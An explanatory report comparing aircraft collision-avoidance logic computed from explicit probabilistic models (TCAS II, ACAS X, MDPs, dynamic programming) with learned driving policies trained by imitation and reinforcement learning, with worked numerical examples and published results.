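# Safety Decisions Computed from an Explicit Model Compared with Safety Decisions Learned from Data

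## What is the difference between solving a model and learning from data?

A safety system monitors a hazardous situation and acts, or tells a person to act, before harm occurs. Airliners carry one that tells the pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close, and many cars carry one that brakes automatically. Each needs a policy, a rule that gives an action for every situation the system can meet. For a long time engineers wrote these rules by hand, including those in TCAS II, the collision avoidance system that airliners have carried since the 1990s. *Model-Based Optimization of Airborne Collision Avoidance Logic* (Kochenderfer, Chryssanthacopoulos and colleagues, 2010) reported that the TCAS II rules had accumulated over decades until engineers had lost the justification for some of them. Correcting one part of the logic could also disrupt another.

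In two newer methods, a computer produces the rule. In one, engineers specify how the world behaves, with probabilities where it is uncertain, and assign each outcome a penalty for how bad it would be. The computer then calculates which action has the lowest expected penalty in each situation. A system whose policy comes from this calculation is an explicit-model system. The fullest example is ACAS X, a family of aircraft collision avoidance systems developed with support from the US Federal Aviation Administration as the successor to TCAS II.

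Learning from data starts from examples or practice. An algorithm adjusts a program, usually a neural network (a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values), until its behaviour matches recordings of skilled people or earns a good score. The resulting program is called a learned policy. The fullest example is end-to-end driving, in which engineers train a single network to turn camera images into steering or a planned path, with no hand-written decision step in between.

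In *Model-free, Model-based, and General Intelligence*, Geffner (2018) refers to the two kinds of program as "solvers" and "learners". Geffner argues that learners have had considerable success but are black boxes that lack the flexibility, transparency and generality of solvers. This judgment is about artificial intelligence in general, and whether it holds for safety decisions depends on details that the two labels don't cover.

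### The parts of a model

A state is a description of the situation at one instant. For two aircraft on converging paths, Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos (2011), in *Robust Airborne Collision Avoidance through Dynamic Programming*, used five quantities: the difference in altitude, the vertical speed of each aircraft, the time left until they are closest, and the advice now on the pilot's display. An action is whatever the system can do next, such as advising a climb, advising a descent or staying silent. The transition model gives the probability of each possible next state after each action. The cost function attaches a number to each bad outcome and to each action that has a price of its own. (Some authors speak of rewards, which are the same numbers with the sign reversed.)

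A Markov decision process, or MDP, consists of states, actions, a transition model and costs. *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) shows a diagram of an MDP with three states. Taking action A in state 2 leads to state 1 with 60 percent probability and back to state 2 with 40 percent probability. Every other pair of state and action has a similar short list of possible next states and their probabilities. Aircraft collision avoidance needs such lists for as many as 10 million states.

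The word "Markov" refers to the assumption that the probabilities for the next state depend only on the present state and action. This restricts designers less than it seems to, because they can include relevant history in the state. For example, pilots take several seconds to respond to advice, so Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos included a countdown to the pilot's response in the state.

Costs need no natural unit because only their relative sizes affect the policy. *Unmanned Aircraft Collision Avoidance Using Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Temizer, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2009) sets the cost of a collision at 1,000, an intrusion into the protected space around the aircraft at 500, and a departure from level flight at 0.1. Multiplying all three by ten would leave the policy unchanged.

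An MDP assumes the current state is known. Because real sensors are noisy, a partially observable MDP (POMDP) adds a model of how sensor readings depend on the true state. The system bases its decisions on a belief state, a probability distribution over the states it might be in, and updates it by Bayes' rule after each new reading.

### Two moments to alert

A small invented example shows what solving a model involves. Two aircraft are converging, and a warning system has two moments at which it can alert the crew. The model assigns a penalty of 1 to an alert, because alerts disturb the flight and reduce the crew's trust, and a penalty of 500 to a collision. If the system alerts at the first moment, a collision risk of 0.001 remains. If it waits, the aircraft will probably drift apart on their own, and the probability that the conflict persists to the second moment is only 0.1. If it does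 persist, there is less time to act, so an alert leaves a collision risk of 0.02, and no alert leaves a risk of 0.5.

The calculation starts with the last decision, which the system faces if the conflict persists at the second moment. Alerting has an expected cost of 1 for the alert plus 0.02 × 500 = 10 for the remaining risk, for a total of 11. Staying silent has an expected cost of 0.5 × 500 = 250. The system should therefore alert, so a conflict that persists at the second moment has an expected cost of 11.

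With that number, the system can choose what to do at the first moment. Alerting then has an expected cost of 1 + 0.001 × 500 = 1.5. Waiting has a cost of 0 in nine cases out of ten and 11 in the tenth, so its expected cost is 0.1 × 11 = 1.1. This is lower, so the system waits. The full policy is to stay silent at the first moment and alert at the second if the conflict is still there.

Waiting carries a collision risk of 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.002, twice the risk of alerting at once. It still has the lower expected cost because it avoids nine alerts in ten, and the cost function counts the extra risk of 0.001 as only half an alert. A reader who disagrees with this result can see which numbers to dispute.

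This way of working backwards is called dynamic programming, and one line states it for any MDP:

J(s) = min over a of [ C(s, a) + Σ T(s, a, s′) J(s′) ]

J(s) is the lowest expected cost any policy can achieve from state s. C(s, a) is the immediate cost of action a in that state, T(s, a, s′) is the probability that state s′ follows, and the sum runs over all next states. In the example, J is 11 for a persisting conflict and 1.1 for the first moment.

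The full-scale calculation also ends in a comparison of expected costs. Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos simulated a head-on encounter, assigning a cost of 1 to a near mid-air collision (two aircraft within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other) and 0.01 to an alert. Fifteen seconds in, the expected cost was 0.012 for advising a descent, 0.013 for giving no alert and 0.020 for advising a climb, so the system advised a descent.

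Noisy sensors change the calculation only a little. Suppose the readings at the second moment give a 40 percent probability that the conflict persists. The expected penalty is then 1 + 0.4 × 10 = 5 for alerting and 0.4 × 250 = 100 for staying silent, so the system should alert even though the conflict has probably ended. A system that acted on the single most likely state would stay silent. Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos object to such policies because they ignore the unsafe possibility when "safe" is slightly more probable than "unsafe".

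### What a learner has instead

Suppose that instead of the probabilities and costs, we have a log of 1,000 encounters like this one. In every encounter the crew waited, then alerted late if the conflict persisted. The log would contain about 100 persisting conflicts and about 2 collisions.

Imitation learning trains a policy to copy recorded expert behaviour. From this log it would produce a policy that waits and then alerts late, which matches the result of the calculation only because the crews happened to behave that way. If they had all alerted at the first moment, the trained policy would do the same. The training never uses the numbers 1 and 500. Plain imitation also copies the two encounters that ended in collision as faithfully as the other 998, so the collisions do not count against the behaviour that preceded them.

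The log also has no evidence about half of the problem: the risk of 0.001 for early alerts and the risk of 0.5 when a conflict persists and nobody alerts. It has little evidence even about late alerts. If the true risks are those of the example, about one log in seven of this size would contain no collisions.

Reinforcement learning does not depend on experts. It trains a policy by trial and error against a reward, so the designer must still say what is good and bad, but nobody has to supply the transition model. The program tries an early alert in some encounters and waits in others, adds up the costs, and comes to favour the course of action with the lower average cost. Because collisions are rare and have a high cost, the running averages fluctuate widely. To separate 1.5 from 1.1 by two standard errors when averaging the total cost of each encounter, a learner would need roughly 19,000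 tries of each course of action. More than 50 of those tries would end in a collision, so nobody will run that experiment with real aircraft.

*From model-based learning to model-free behaviour with Meta-Interpretive Learning*, a 2025 paper, describes this tradeoff in general terms. A solver can predict the effects of its actions and plan ahead, but it needs knowledge of its environment. A controller, the paper's term for a program that acts without a model, doesn't need that knowledge, but it has to explore and cannot plan. The solver in the example needed four probabilities. A solver for a car in city traffic would need a description of how pedestrians, cyclists and other drivers behave. Much of the appeal of learning is that such a description is far harder to write down.

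### Where the data enter

Both kinds of system use data, and the usual labels do not separate them. MGHPCC's *ACAS X*, a web page from a Massachusetts computing centre, describes the aircraft system as using machine learning, although that system's decisions are computed from an explicit model.

Radar recordings played a large part in the development of ACAS X. Kochenderfer, Espindle and colleagues (2008), in *Correlated Encounter Model for Cooperative Aircraft in the National Airspace System*, used nine months of recordings from more than 120 radar sensors across the United States. The recordings covered about 21 million flight hours by aircraft with individually assigned transponder codes and 2.9 million by aircraft using the common code for visual flight. The team used them to fit an encounter model, a statistical model of how aircraft behave near one another. The model uses Bayesian networks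 to represent how each variable depends on others.

That model was meant to generate test encounters. The transition model used in the optimisation is much simpler. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) explains that the intruding aircraft accelerates at random, following a bell curve centred on zero. In an early version, Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos assumed that the curve's width was 3 feet per second squared and noted that it could be estimated from radar data. The 2010 study had used 1 foot per second squared for its simplified problem.

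The recordings still influenced the policy through the people who developed it. Kochenderfer and colleagues (2012) describe six rounds in which the development team tested a trial version of the logic on recorded and simulated encounters, agreed on changes and made them.

The two kinds of system differ in when they use data and in whether a person can read the model and the costs. An explicit-model system uses data to help set the numbers in a written model, then calculates the policy from those numbers. Anyone with the same inputs can repeat the calculation. In a learned policy, data determine the behaviour directly. Several designs fall between these two, and they differ in which parts a person can still read.

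In the method closest to ACAS X, engineers estimate a model from records and then solve it. Kochenderfer and colleagues recommended this in 2010, with the transition model estimated from recorded operations and the sensor model based on manufacturers' specifications. With the log of 1,000 encounters, engineers could estimate the 0.1 and the 0.02. The model would still have blanks for the 0.001 and the 0.5, which they would have to fill from another source, perhaps calculations of how fast an aircraft can climb. A policy learned by imitation from the same log has the same two gaps, but nothing in the policy shows where they are.

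Reinforcement learning in a simulator comes further along, and is the natural answer to the 50 collisions. Somebody has to program the simulator, so the model of the world and the reward are both written down. But the policy is learned by trial and error, is usually stored in a neural network, and isn't guaranteed to be the best one for that model. Katz and colleagues report that researchers have tried this for aircraft, partly because it doesn't require dividing the continuous range of states into a grid, as dynamic programming in ACAS X does. They consider such techniques often brittle and in need of careful tuning. The 2010 study raised a different concern, that a system that keeps learning in service would suit neither standardisation nor certification. It proposed learning the policy beforehand, freezing it and evaluating it like any other.

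A neural network can also be trained after the model has been solved. Temizer and colleagues suggested running a slow solver on a large collection of situations and training a network to reproduce its decisions, and others have since used networks to compress the table of costs that ACAS X uses in flight. The model and costs behind such a network can still be inspected, but the network only approximates the policy they imply, so somebody has to check how close the approximation is.

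Planning with a learned world model reverses that arrangement. The program first learns from experience to predict what follows each action, then uses those predictions to choose. *On the link between conscious function and general intelligence in humans and machines*, a 2022 paper, reports that agents built this way have matched the performance of model-free agents with orders of magnitude fewer samples. Such a program has a transition model and may plan with it much as a solver does, but it belongs with learned policies because the model consists of network weights that nobody wrote. An inspector who wanted its counterpart to the 0.02, the risk that remains after a late alert, could not look it up and would have to estimate it by testing.

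## How does a collision avoidance system computed from a model choose its advice?

ACAS Xa, the version of ACAS X for airliners, gives pilots the same kinds of instruction as TCAS II: climb, descend, level off, or keep the present vertical speed. These instructions are called resolution advisories. Both systems also use the same radio link to coordinate with other aircraft. They differ mainly in how they use the track of the other aircraft, called the intruder, to choose an advisory.

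### The rules of TCAS II

TCAS II extends both flight paths in straight lines. For example, an intruder four nautical miles away and closing at 480 knots will arrive in 30 seconds. TCAS II makes a similar calculation for altitude. If the time left and the projected miss distance are both below set thresholds, it issues an advisory. ICAO's *Amendment 91 to Annex 10 Volume IV* (2022), which revised the international standards for these systems, lists nominal warning times of 15 to 35 seconds, with longer times generally applying at higher altitudes.

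TCAS II chooses a direction by projecting a standard climb and a standard descent and picking the one that leaves more vertical separation when the aircraft are closest. In both projections, the pilot does nothing for five seconds and then accelerates at a quarter of the acceleration of gravity until the aircraft reaches the advised vertical speed. TCAS II then selects the weakest advisory in the chosen direction that still provides enough separation. In an example from Katz and colleagues, the aircraft need 400 feet of separation and the chosen direction is down. The possible advisories are to limit the climb to 500 feet per minute, to stop climbing, to descend at 1,500 feet per minute and to descend at 2,500 feet per minute. The first two would leave less than 400 feet, so TCAS II advises a descent at 1,500 feet per minute.

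Katz and colleagues cite an estimate that TCAS II reduces the risk of a mid-air collision by a factor of about 8 if one aircraft carries it, and about 62 if both carry it and both crews follow the advice.

The weakness of TCAS II is that it considers only one future at a time. Real pilots respond early, late or not at all, and intruders change course. Over Überlingen in 2002, one crew did not follow the system's advice. Engineers added many special rules to handle such cases, which made the system hard to change. *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System* (Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson, 2013) reports that the latest version, TCAS II 7.1, contained only a few changes but took nearly six years to develop and validate. It also reports that more than 80 percent of recorded TCAS II alerts in the United States came during normal operations. About half came when two aircraft passed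 each other with a planned vertical separation of 500 feet.

### The model behind ACAS X

ACAS X replaces the single projection with a model of many possible futures. Its vertical logic uses the five state variables described earlier.

A computer can solve the problem only if the number of states is finite, so the engineers lay a grid over these variables. *Optimized Airborne Collision Avoidance in Mixed Equipage Environments* (Asmar and Kochenderfer, 2013) uses 31 values for relative altitude, 25 for each aircraft's vertical speed, 41 for the time until the aircraft lose horizontal separation and 19 for the state of the advisory. Multiplying these numbers gives about 15 million states.

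In the transition model, both the pilot's delay and the intruder's acceleration are random. Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer warn in *Collision Avoidance System Optimization with Probabilistic Pilot Response Models* that logic optimised for a pilot who always responds in the same way can become less safe when a real pilot responds differently. ACAS X therefore uses a geometric distribution, in which a pilot who has not yet responded has the same chance of starting in each second. Asmar and Kochenderfer set the average delay at five seconds for a first advisory and three seconds for later ones. If the chance is one in five per second, a fifth of pilots respond in the first second and about a third have still not responded after five. This distribution is also convenient because the state does not have to record how long the pilot has already taken.

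Asmar and Kochenderfer assigned penalties for both safety and disturbance: 1 for a near mid-air collision, 0.0025 for an alert, 0.008 for reversing an advisory and 0.009 for strengthening one. A climb or descent advisory carries an extra penalty of 0.01 if the aircraft are already more than 500 feet apart in altitude. Each second without an advisory earns a reward of one billionth, which favors ending advisories once the danger has passed. The penalty for 400 alerts equals the penalty for one near mid-air collision. The designers arrived at these values through repeated tuning.

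### Working backwards from the collision

Dynamic programming starts when the aircraft lose horizontal separation. The cost at that point is 1 if their altitudes are within 100 feet of each other and 0 otherwise.

The calculation then moves one second back. Kochenderfer and colleagues illustrate this in their 2012 article with a grid in which each column is a moment in time and each row is a relative altitude. In a simplified example with invented probabilities and no pilot delay, the aircraft is in the box directly before the collision box, and a climb advisory moves it up one row with probability 0.8, up two rows with probability 0.1, and not at all with probability 0.1. The expected cost of advising a climb is 0.0025 for the alert plus 0.1 × 1 for the remaining risk, or 0.1025. A descent has the same cost by symmetry. Without an advisory, the aircraft stays in its row with probability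 0.8, so the expected cost is 0.8. The lowest expected cost in this box is 0.1025, and the calculation for the previous column uses this value.

The computer repeats this for every box in a column and then for every earlier column. Each column depends only on the one after it, so the computer never has to list whole trajectories. Kochenderfer and colleagues note that there are more possible trajectories than particles in the universe, yet the calculation took about ten minutes on an ordinary desktop computer.

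The calculation produces the logic table, which took up about 300 megabytes in that version. For each grid point, the table holds the expected cost of issuing each available advisory and of issuing none. To change the system's behaviour, engineers change the model or the costs, rerun the calculation and load the new table into the aircraft, so manufacturers do not have to translate new rules into code.

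### Waiting and silence

Engineers can plot the lowest-cost action for each combination of altitude and time. In plots from a simplified model, Kochenderfer and colleagues found two features that nobody had written into the system.

When both aircraft are flying level at almost the same altitude, the computed policy delays its alert. TCAS II does not. The delay surprised many people who had worked on TCAS II for years.

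The delay results from the random accelerations. Suppose two level aircraft at the same altitude are 20 seconds from passing each other, and each receives a new random vertical acceleration every second, with a standard deviation of 3 feet per second squared. By the time they pass, their altitude difference has a standard deviation of about 220 feet. The chance that they will be within 100 feet vertically is about 35 percent, so an immediate advisory would be unnecessary in nearly two cases out of three. In the other cases, it might send the pilot the same way the intruder is about to go, and the system would have to reverse it. A few seconds later, one aircraft will probably be above the other, and the right direction will be clearer.

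The other feature is that the policy gives no advisory just before a collision. The simplified model assumes that a pilot needs exactly five seconds to respond. With less time than that, an advisory cannot change the outcome but still incurs the penalty for alerting, so any penalty above zero is enough to rule it out.

The policy stops alerting shortly before a collision because the model assumes that the pilot will not respond immediately. When Kochenderfer and colleagues allowed for immediate responses, the policy kept alerting until closer to the collision. The model used for ACAS X allows for a wide range of delays, so a late advisory has some chance of helping.

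### From table to advice

Once a second, ACAS X uses new sensor readings to update its belief state, whereas TCAS II works with a single best estimate.

Real encounters rarely fall on a grid point, so ACAS X interpolates. If the cost of giving no advisory is 0.04 at an altitude difference of 200 feet and 0.02 at 300 feet, the system uses 0.03 at 250 feet. It does the same for the vertical speeds. This is one reason the table contains costs and not just the best action, because there is no advisory halfway between "climb" and "descend".

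The system then averages the costs over the belief state, adds any online costs and chooses the advisory with the lowest total:

advice = the action a that minimises Σ b(s) J(s, a) + online cost of a

Here b(s) is the probability of state s in the belief state, and J(s, a) is the cost in the table. Combining a belief state with a table solved for known states is called QMDP.

Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos's *Partially-Controlled Markov Decision Processes for Collision Avoidance Systems* follows an early version of the system through one simulated encounter without sensor noise. Seventeen seconds in, the system advised a descent because that had the lowest expected cost, 0.00928, compared with 0.00972 for no advisory and 0.0113 for a climb. The intruder then began to descend faster, and three seconds later the system reversed its advice to a climb. The aircraft were 595 feet apart vertically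 when they were closest horizontally. In the same encounter, TCAS II alerted 13 seconds earlier than the system did, reversed from a climb to a descent, and left a vertical separation of only 44 feet.

Online costs handle requirements that would make the table too large. For example, Asmar and Kochenderfer added a cost of 0.05 for issuing a new advisory within ten seconds of ending the last one. Including this in the table would have required another state variable to count those seconds, multiplying the number of states roughly tenfold. Other online costs are infinite and work as prohibitions. One blocks any advisory during the first three seconds of a new track, while the estimate of the intruder's motion settles, and others block advisories close to the ground.

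### Encounters with other equipped aircraft

If two aircraft both carry a collision avoidance system, they must not both climb or both descend. ACAS X prevents this with the same method as TCAS II. An aircraft that selects a climb sends the other a "do not climb" message, and the other system then puts an infinite online cost on climbing. If both select the same direction at once, the aircraft with the lower transponder address keeps its choice and the other must reverse.

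The table does not account for any of this because the designers solved it for an intruder with no collision avoidance system. The joint problem is too large to solve. Asmar and Kochenderfer used 500,000 simulated encounters between two equipped aircraft to test how much the added coordination matters. They measured the risk ratio, which is the probability of a near mid-air collision with the system divided by the probability without it.

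The risk ratio for two ACAS X aircraft without coordination was 4.9 percent, more than five times the 0.88 percent for two TCAS II aircraft. Requiring the two aircraft's advisories to have compatible directions reduced it to 1.07 percent, still worse than TCAS II. Adding a rule that an aircraft's first advisory must be compatible with one the other aircraft has already issued reduced it to 0.59 percent. The remaining online costs, including a ten-second ban on certain reversals, reduced it to 0.33 percent. In all four versions, ACAS X alerted in 28 percent of encounters, compared with 53 percent for TCAS II. The optimised table was enough to reduce alerts, but in these encounters ACAS X became safer than TCAS II only after people added rules by hand.

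The two systems also work together. When one aircraft carried ACAS X and the other TCAS II, the risk ratio was 0.37 percent if the ACAS X aircraft had priority and 0.29 percent if the TCAS II aircraft did.

Several intruders at once are a harder problem. Each additional intruder would add at least three state variables, and on Asmar and Kochenderfer's grid a second one would raise the number of states from 15 million to roughly 480 billion. ACAS X instead looks up the costs for each intruder separately and combines them. Asmar and Kochenderfer compare two ways to do this with an invented example:

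| | No alert | Climb | Descend |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Cost for intruder 1 | 13 | 11 | 7 |
| Cost for intruder 2 | 15 | 0 | 8 |
| Sum | 28 | 11 | 15 |
| Higher of the two | 15 | 11 | 8 |

Adding the costs for the two intruders favours a climb, which is excellent for avoiding the second intruder but poor for avoiding the first. ACAS X instead uses the higher of the two costs, which favours a descent. Adding would also count the cost of a single alert once for each intruder, which could delay the alert.

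The combined costs never produce an alert earlier than the costs for a single intruder would, although an aircraft caught between two others may need an earlier alert to pass above or below both. In simulations with two equipped aircraft and one unequipped aircraft, ACAS X had a lower total risk than TCAS II. But it caused about 43 percent more near mid-air collisions than TCAS II did in encounters where none would have happened without a collision avoidance system. Many of these occurred when an advisory to avoid the other equipped aircraft led to a manoeuvre towards the unequipped one.

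### What the approximations give up

The table is the best policy only for a simplified version of the problem. Some simplifications affect how behaviour is modelled, such as the random accelerations, and others were made because the exact calculation would be too large.

The coarse grid loses detail. Asmar and Kochenderfer's 31 altitude values cover 8,000 feet, so they are 267 feet apart on average, while the band in which a near mid-air collision can occur is 200 feet deep. Interpolation assumes that costs change linearly between grid points, which blurs the band's edges. A finer grid would help, but doubling the number of values for altitude and for both vertical speeds would make the table eight times as large. Asmar and Kochenderfer kept this grid because earlier studies had found it acceptable.

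A larger simplification reduces all horizontal motion to one variable, the time until the aircraft lose horizontal separation. Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos explain how this works. A full description of the encounter needs seven variables, four for vertical motion and advice and three for horizontal motion. They split it into two smaller problems. The vertical problem gives the expected cost of each advisory if the time left is known to be exactly k seconds. The horizontal problem gives the probability that the time left is k seconds. In flight, the system combines them:

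J(s, a) = Σ D(k) J(k, v, a)

D(k) is the probability that k seconds remain, v is the vertical part of the state, and the sum also includes the possibility that the aircraft do not come close within the period considered. This method reduced the storage needed for the tables from more than a terabyte to about 500 megabytes.

The split is valid only if the advice does not affect horizontal motion, so the model does not cover a pilot who turns in response to an advisory. The calculation also stops when the aircraft first come within 500 feet horizontally. That is usually enough, but two aircraft on nearly parallel paths can stay that close for some time, and the table does not account for their vertical separation during that time.

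Using the probabilities for the time left, instead of a single estimate, greatly reduced alerts in simulation. In a million simulated encounters, TCAS II alerted in 994,640, a version that used only a single estimate alerted in 939,745, and a version that used the full distribution alerted in 540,113. The full-distribution version had 2 near mid-air collisions, compared with 101 for TCAS II. However, the simulation used the same assumptions about aircraft motion as the optimisation, and Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos caution that only more realistic encounters could show how large the benefit would be.

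QMDP averages the costs in the table over the system's belief state, which accounts for present uncertainty. But those costs come from a problem in which the state is always known, so QMDP optimistically assumes that the sensors will remove all uncertainty after one step.

In an invented example, an intruder is equally likely to be slightly above or slightly below. An advisory in the right direction has an expected cost of 0.01, and one in the wrong direction has an expected cost of 0.2. If waiting a second reveals the right direction, the cost is 0.02. QMDP compares 0.5 × 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.105 for acting now with 0.02 for waiting, so it waits. But some transponders report altitude only in steps of 100 feet, so the next reading may not show which direction is right. The true cost of waiting is then higher than 0.02, and the system may underestimate it again a second later. Splitting vertical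 from horizontal motion creates a similar bias, because each cost it combines is calculated as if the time left will be known from then on.

QMDP also never takes an action to gain information. This probably matters little here, since the sensors keep tracking the intruder whatever the advisory. It would matter more for a robot that has to move to see around a corner.

### How much better is it than TCAS II?

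In simulations reported by ICAO, the United Nations agency for civil aviation, ACAS Xa reduced the probability of a near mid-air collision by about 20 percent compared with TCAS II 7.1. This is the most relevant figure because it concerns the version that became an international standard. ACAS Xa also gave fewer unnecessary alerts and reversals, though ICAO does not say how many fewer.

Prototypes had shown larger gains. *ACAS X* (Rosenkrans, 2014), an article for the Flight Safety Foundation, reports interim results presented by Michael Castle, an engineer working on the project for the US Federal Aviation Administration. The table below compares them with the other results.

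| Source | What the test covered | Risk of near mid-air collision, compared with TCAS II | Alerts, compared with TCAS II |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2012 | Early prototype | 47% lower | 40% fewer |
| Holland and colleagues, 2013 | Prototype after nine rounds of tuning | 59% lower | 50% or 59% fewer |
| Asmar and Kochenderfer, 2013 | Prototype, both aircraft equipped | 63% lower | 47% fewer |
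| Rosenkrans, 2014 | Prototype that also used satellite-based position reports | 40–60% lower | 30–40% fewer |
| ICAO, 2022 | Standardised ACAS Xa | About 20% lower | Fewer unnecessary alerts, no figure |

Holland and colleagues report a 59 percent fall in alerts in their summary but a 50 percent fall in their detailed results. They measured a smaller fall, 28 percent, in the most disruptive alerts, those that tell a pilot to start a climb or descent.

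The logic, the tracking data and some of the simulated encounters differed between these tests, so the table cannot show why the safety gain is smaller in the standardised version. It does show that a prototype's results are a poor guide to how well the system that airlines can install performs.

A 20 percent reduction is also small compared with the reduction TCAS II had already achieved. If TCAS II on one aircraft leaves an eighth of the original risk, cutting that remaining risk by 20 percent leaves a tenth. The clearer benefit in the prototype tests is that pilots receive far fewer alerts with no loss of safety.

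Even that benefit depended on what the model contained. In 2012 the prototype issued 38 percent more alerts than TCAS II when aircraft approached parallel runways side by side. Kochenderfer and colleagues attributed the extra alerts to the optimisation model, which did not include such approaches. The designers responded with a variant, ACAS Xo, with a special mode for parallel runways.

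## How does a learned policy decide, and how does it compare on the same task?

ACAS X needed a special mode for parallel runways because its traffic model did not cover parallel approaches. Air traffic has few such procedures, so engineers can add them one at a time. City driving has many more special cases, such as delivery vans blocking lanes, children running out from between parked cars and police officers waving drivers through red lights. Leading developers of automated cars train neural networks on recorded driving and in simulation instead of writing a model of all these cases.

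### From images to a planned path

UniAD, a 2023 research model, is a convenient example because each of its parts has a name. *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones* (Look, 2026) describes how it works. The network converts camera images into features, long lists of numbers that represent the surroundings. Successive modules use the features to track other road users, map the road, forecast where everyone will go and predict which areas other vehicles will occupy. The planner uses the features from all these modules to output six waypoints, the positions the car should reach at half-second intervals over the next three seconds. A controller turns the waypoints into steering and braking, and the cycle repeats with new images.

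Other designs add radar or lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) explain in their survey, *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, that early networks turned a camera image directly into a steering command. Current networks usually keep intermediate steps like UniAD's, but they still count as end-to-end because training adjusts the parts together to improve the final plan.

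No engineer chose these features, unlike the state variables in ACAS X. In older driving software, a programmer might have described a vehicle by its type, its speed and whether its turn signal was on. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* reports that the network in Waymo's driverless taxis learns its own description of each object. For a pedestrian, that might include the position of the head, arms and legs.

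### Imitation, then practice

Training usually starts with imitation. The network receives the sensor data from one moment of a recorded drive and outputs waypoints. A formula called the training objective measures how far these waypoints are from the path the human driver took. An algorithm then works backwards through the network, slightly changing each of its weights (adjustable values) to reduce the error. After many repetitions on many recordings, the network's paths resemble the drivers'.

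Distance from a recorded path is a crude measure of good driving. Suppose a driver passed a parked van with one metre to spare. A path half a metre closer to the van is more dangerous than a path half a metre further away, but both have the same error.

Averaging causes a different problem. Suppose there is an obstacle in the middle of a wide lane, and half the recorded drivers passed 1.5 metres to the left of it and half 1.5 metres to the right. If the network plans to pass at an offset of x metres, its average squared error is:

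½(x − 1.5)² + ½(x + 1.5)² = x² + 2.25

The error is smallest when x is 0, which takes the car straight into the obstacle. A planner can avoid this by assigning probabilities to several possible paths, as some newer designs do.

Researchers have also changed what the network imitates. In Learning by Cheating, a method Guan and colleagues describe, a teacher network first learns to drive with access to the true state of its surroundings. A student network that receives only images then learns to copy the teacher. ChauffeurNet added artificial examples in which the car had strayed from its course, because recordings of good driving contain few recoveries and a network's small errors can grow.

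Reinforcement learning can follow imitation. Guan and colleagues find it less common in driving research, but see a role for it in teaching a policy to recover from its own mistakes and handle traffic that reacts. Developers can run this training in simulation, where collisions like the 50 in the earlier example injure no one. Waymo (2026) reports that its driving system covers billions of miles in virtual worlds, some of them generated by a neural network. If the simulator is learned, much of the transition model also consists of weights.

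The weights of an end-to-end driving network contain what it has learned about how traffic moves and how much risk is acceptable, with no counterpart to the ACAS X logic table or the penalties behind it. Engineers influence the weights through the choice of recordings, the training objective and any reward. They could make ACAS X alert less often by raising one penalty and recalculating the table, but to make the network brake less often, they have to change the data or the objective, train again and test whether the change worked.

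Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a loop of this kind. A model called the Critic flags poor driving in the taxis' records, and Waymo generates better alternatives to use as training data. Waymo tests the retrained system in simulation before putting it on the road.

### Why not write the model down?

The best argument for learning is that nobody knows how to write a usable transition model of a city street. ACAS X needs about 15 million states for two aircraft. A junction with ten other road users would need 10⁴⁰ states if each user were described by four numbers (two for position, one for speed and one for direction) and each number could take ten values.

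Even when there are too many possible situations to solve them all, a planner can search a few seconds ahead from the present one. Specifying the probabilities is harder, because whether a pedestrian at the kerb will step out may depend on where she is looking, how fast the car is approaching and whether her friend has already crossed. Dmitri Dolgov, Waymo's co-chief executive, told Understanding AI that engineers cannot simply list a set of variables sufficient for good driving.

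The cost function is just as hard to write. Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, has said that the company once preferred separate modules because they were much easier to debug, but found that "codifying human values was really difficult". For example, a driver who comes to a deep puddle on a quiet road may briefly use the oncoming lane to avoid it. A written cost function would need penalties for driving through the puddle and for crossing the line, and the penalty for crossing would have to depend on how far ahead the driver can see. Recordings of human drivers contain many such trade-offs for which nobody has written penalties.

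Learned systems can also respond to situations that their designers did not list. Waymo gives the example of a burning vehicle ahead. The lanes past it may be clear, so a planner that only checks for free space would continue. Waymo's system includes a vision-language model, a network trained on both images and text, which can signal that the car should turn around or take another route.

Guan and colleagues note that engineers who build separate modules often train the detection module on a score that has little to do with driving. Scoring a detector by the share of objects it finds penalizes a missed parked car behind the vehicle as much as a missed child in front of it. Training the whole system on the final path gives the child more weight if the recorded drivers braked for children.

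More data can then improve the policy without anyone rewriting it. In published results that Look collected, a learned driver called DriveZero scored 42.6 out of 100 in a photorealistic driving simulator, and a version trained with additional simulated data scored 48.7. The gain came mostly from medium- and high-difficulty scenarios. In the most extreme scenarios, the score fell slightly, from 28.7 to 27.6.

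### How much of a deployed car is end to end?

Waymo's driverless taxis use a neural network with three main parts, according to the company's 2025 description. One combines camera, lidar and radar data for fast reactions, and another, a vision-language model, interprets unusual scenes. Both feed the third, the World Decoder, which predicts what other road users will do and generates paths for the car. During training, error signals pass back through all three parts. Waymo first trains very large teacher models and then trains smaller ones, which can run in a car, to reproduce their behaviour.

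By this report's definition, that network is end-to-end, but the complete car is not, because a separate validation layer checks every path the network proposes. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) explains that this layer also uses AI and checks paths against physical limits and traffic laws. Alongside its learned features, the network outputs recognisable objects and road elements, which the layer can check. The car also uses detailed maps. Waymo rejects designs in which a single network goes from pixels to steering without other components. Its head of onboard software said in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that even the best AI models still hallucinate.

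Tesla is closer to the single-network design. Its Full Self-Driving (Supervised) system, or FSD, uses eight cameras and needs an attentive human driver who can take over. Tesla's *Article 39*, a filing in support of European approval, describes the core of the system as a neural network that imitates good human driving. The filing gives much less detail about the architecture than Waymo does. It includes a count of automatic emergency braking activations while FSD is driving, so the network is apparently not the only software that can apply the brakes. Understanding AI suggests that Tesla, like its competitor Wayve, may play down how modular its system is.

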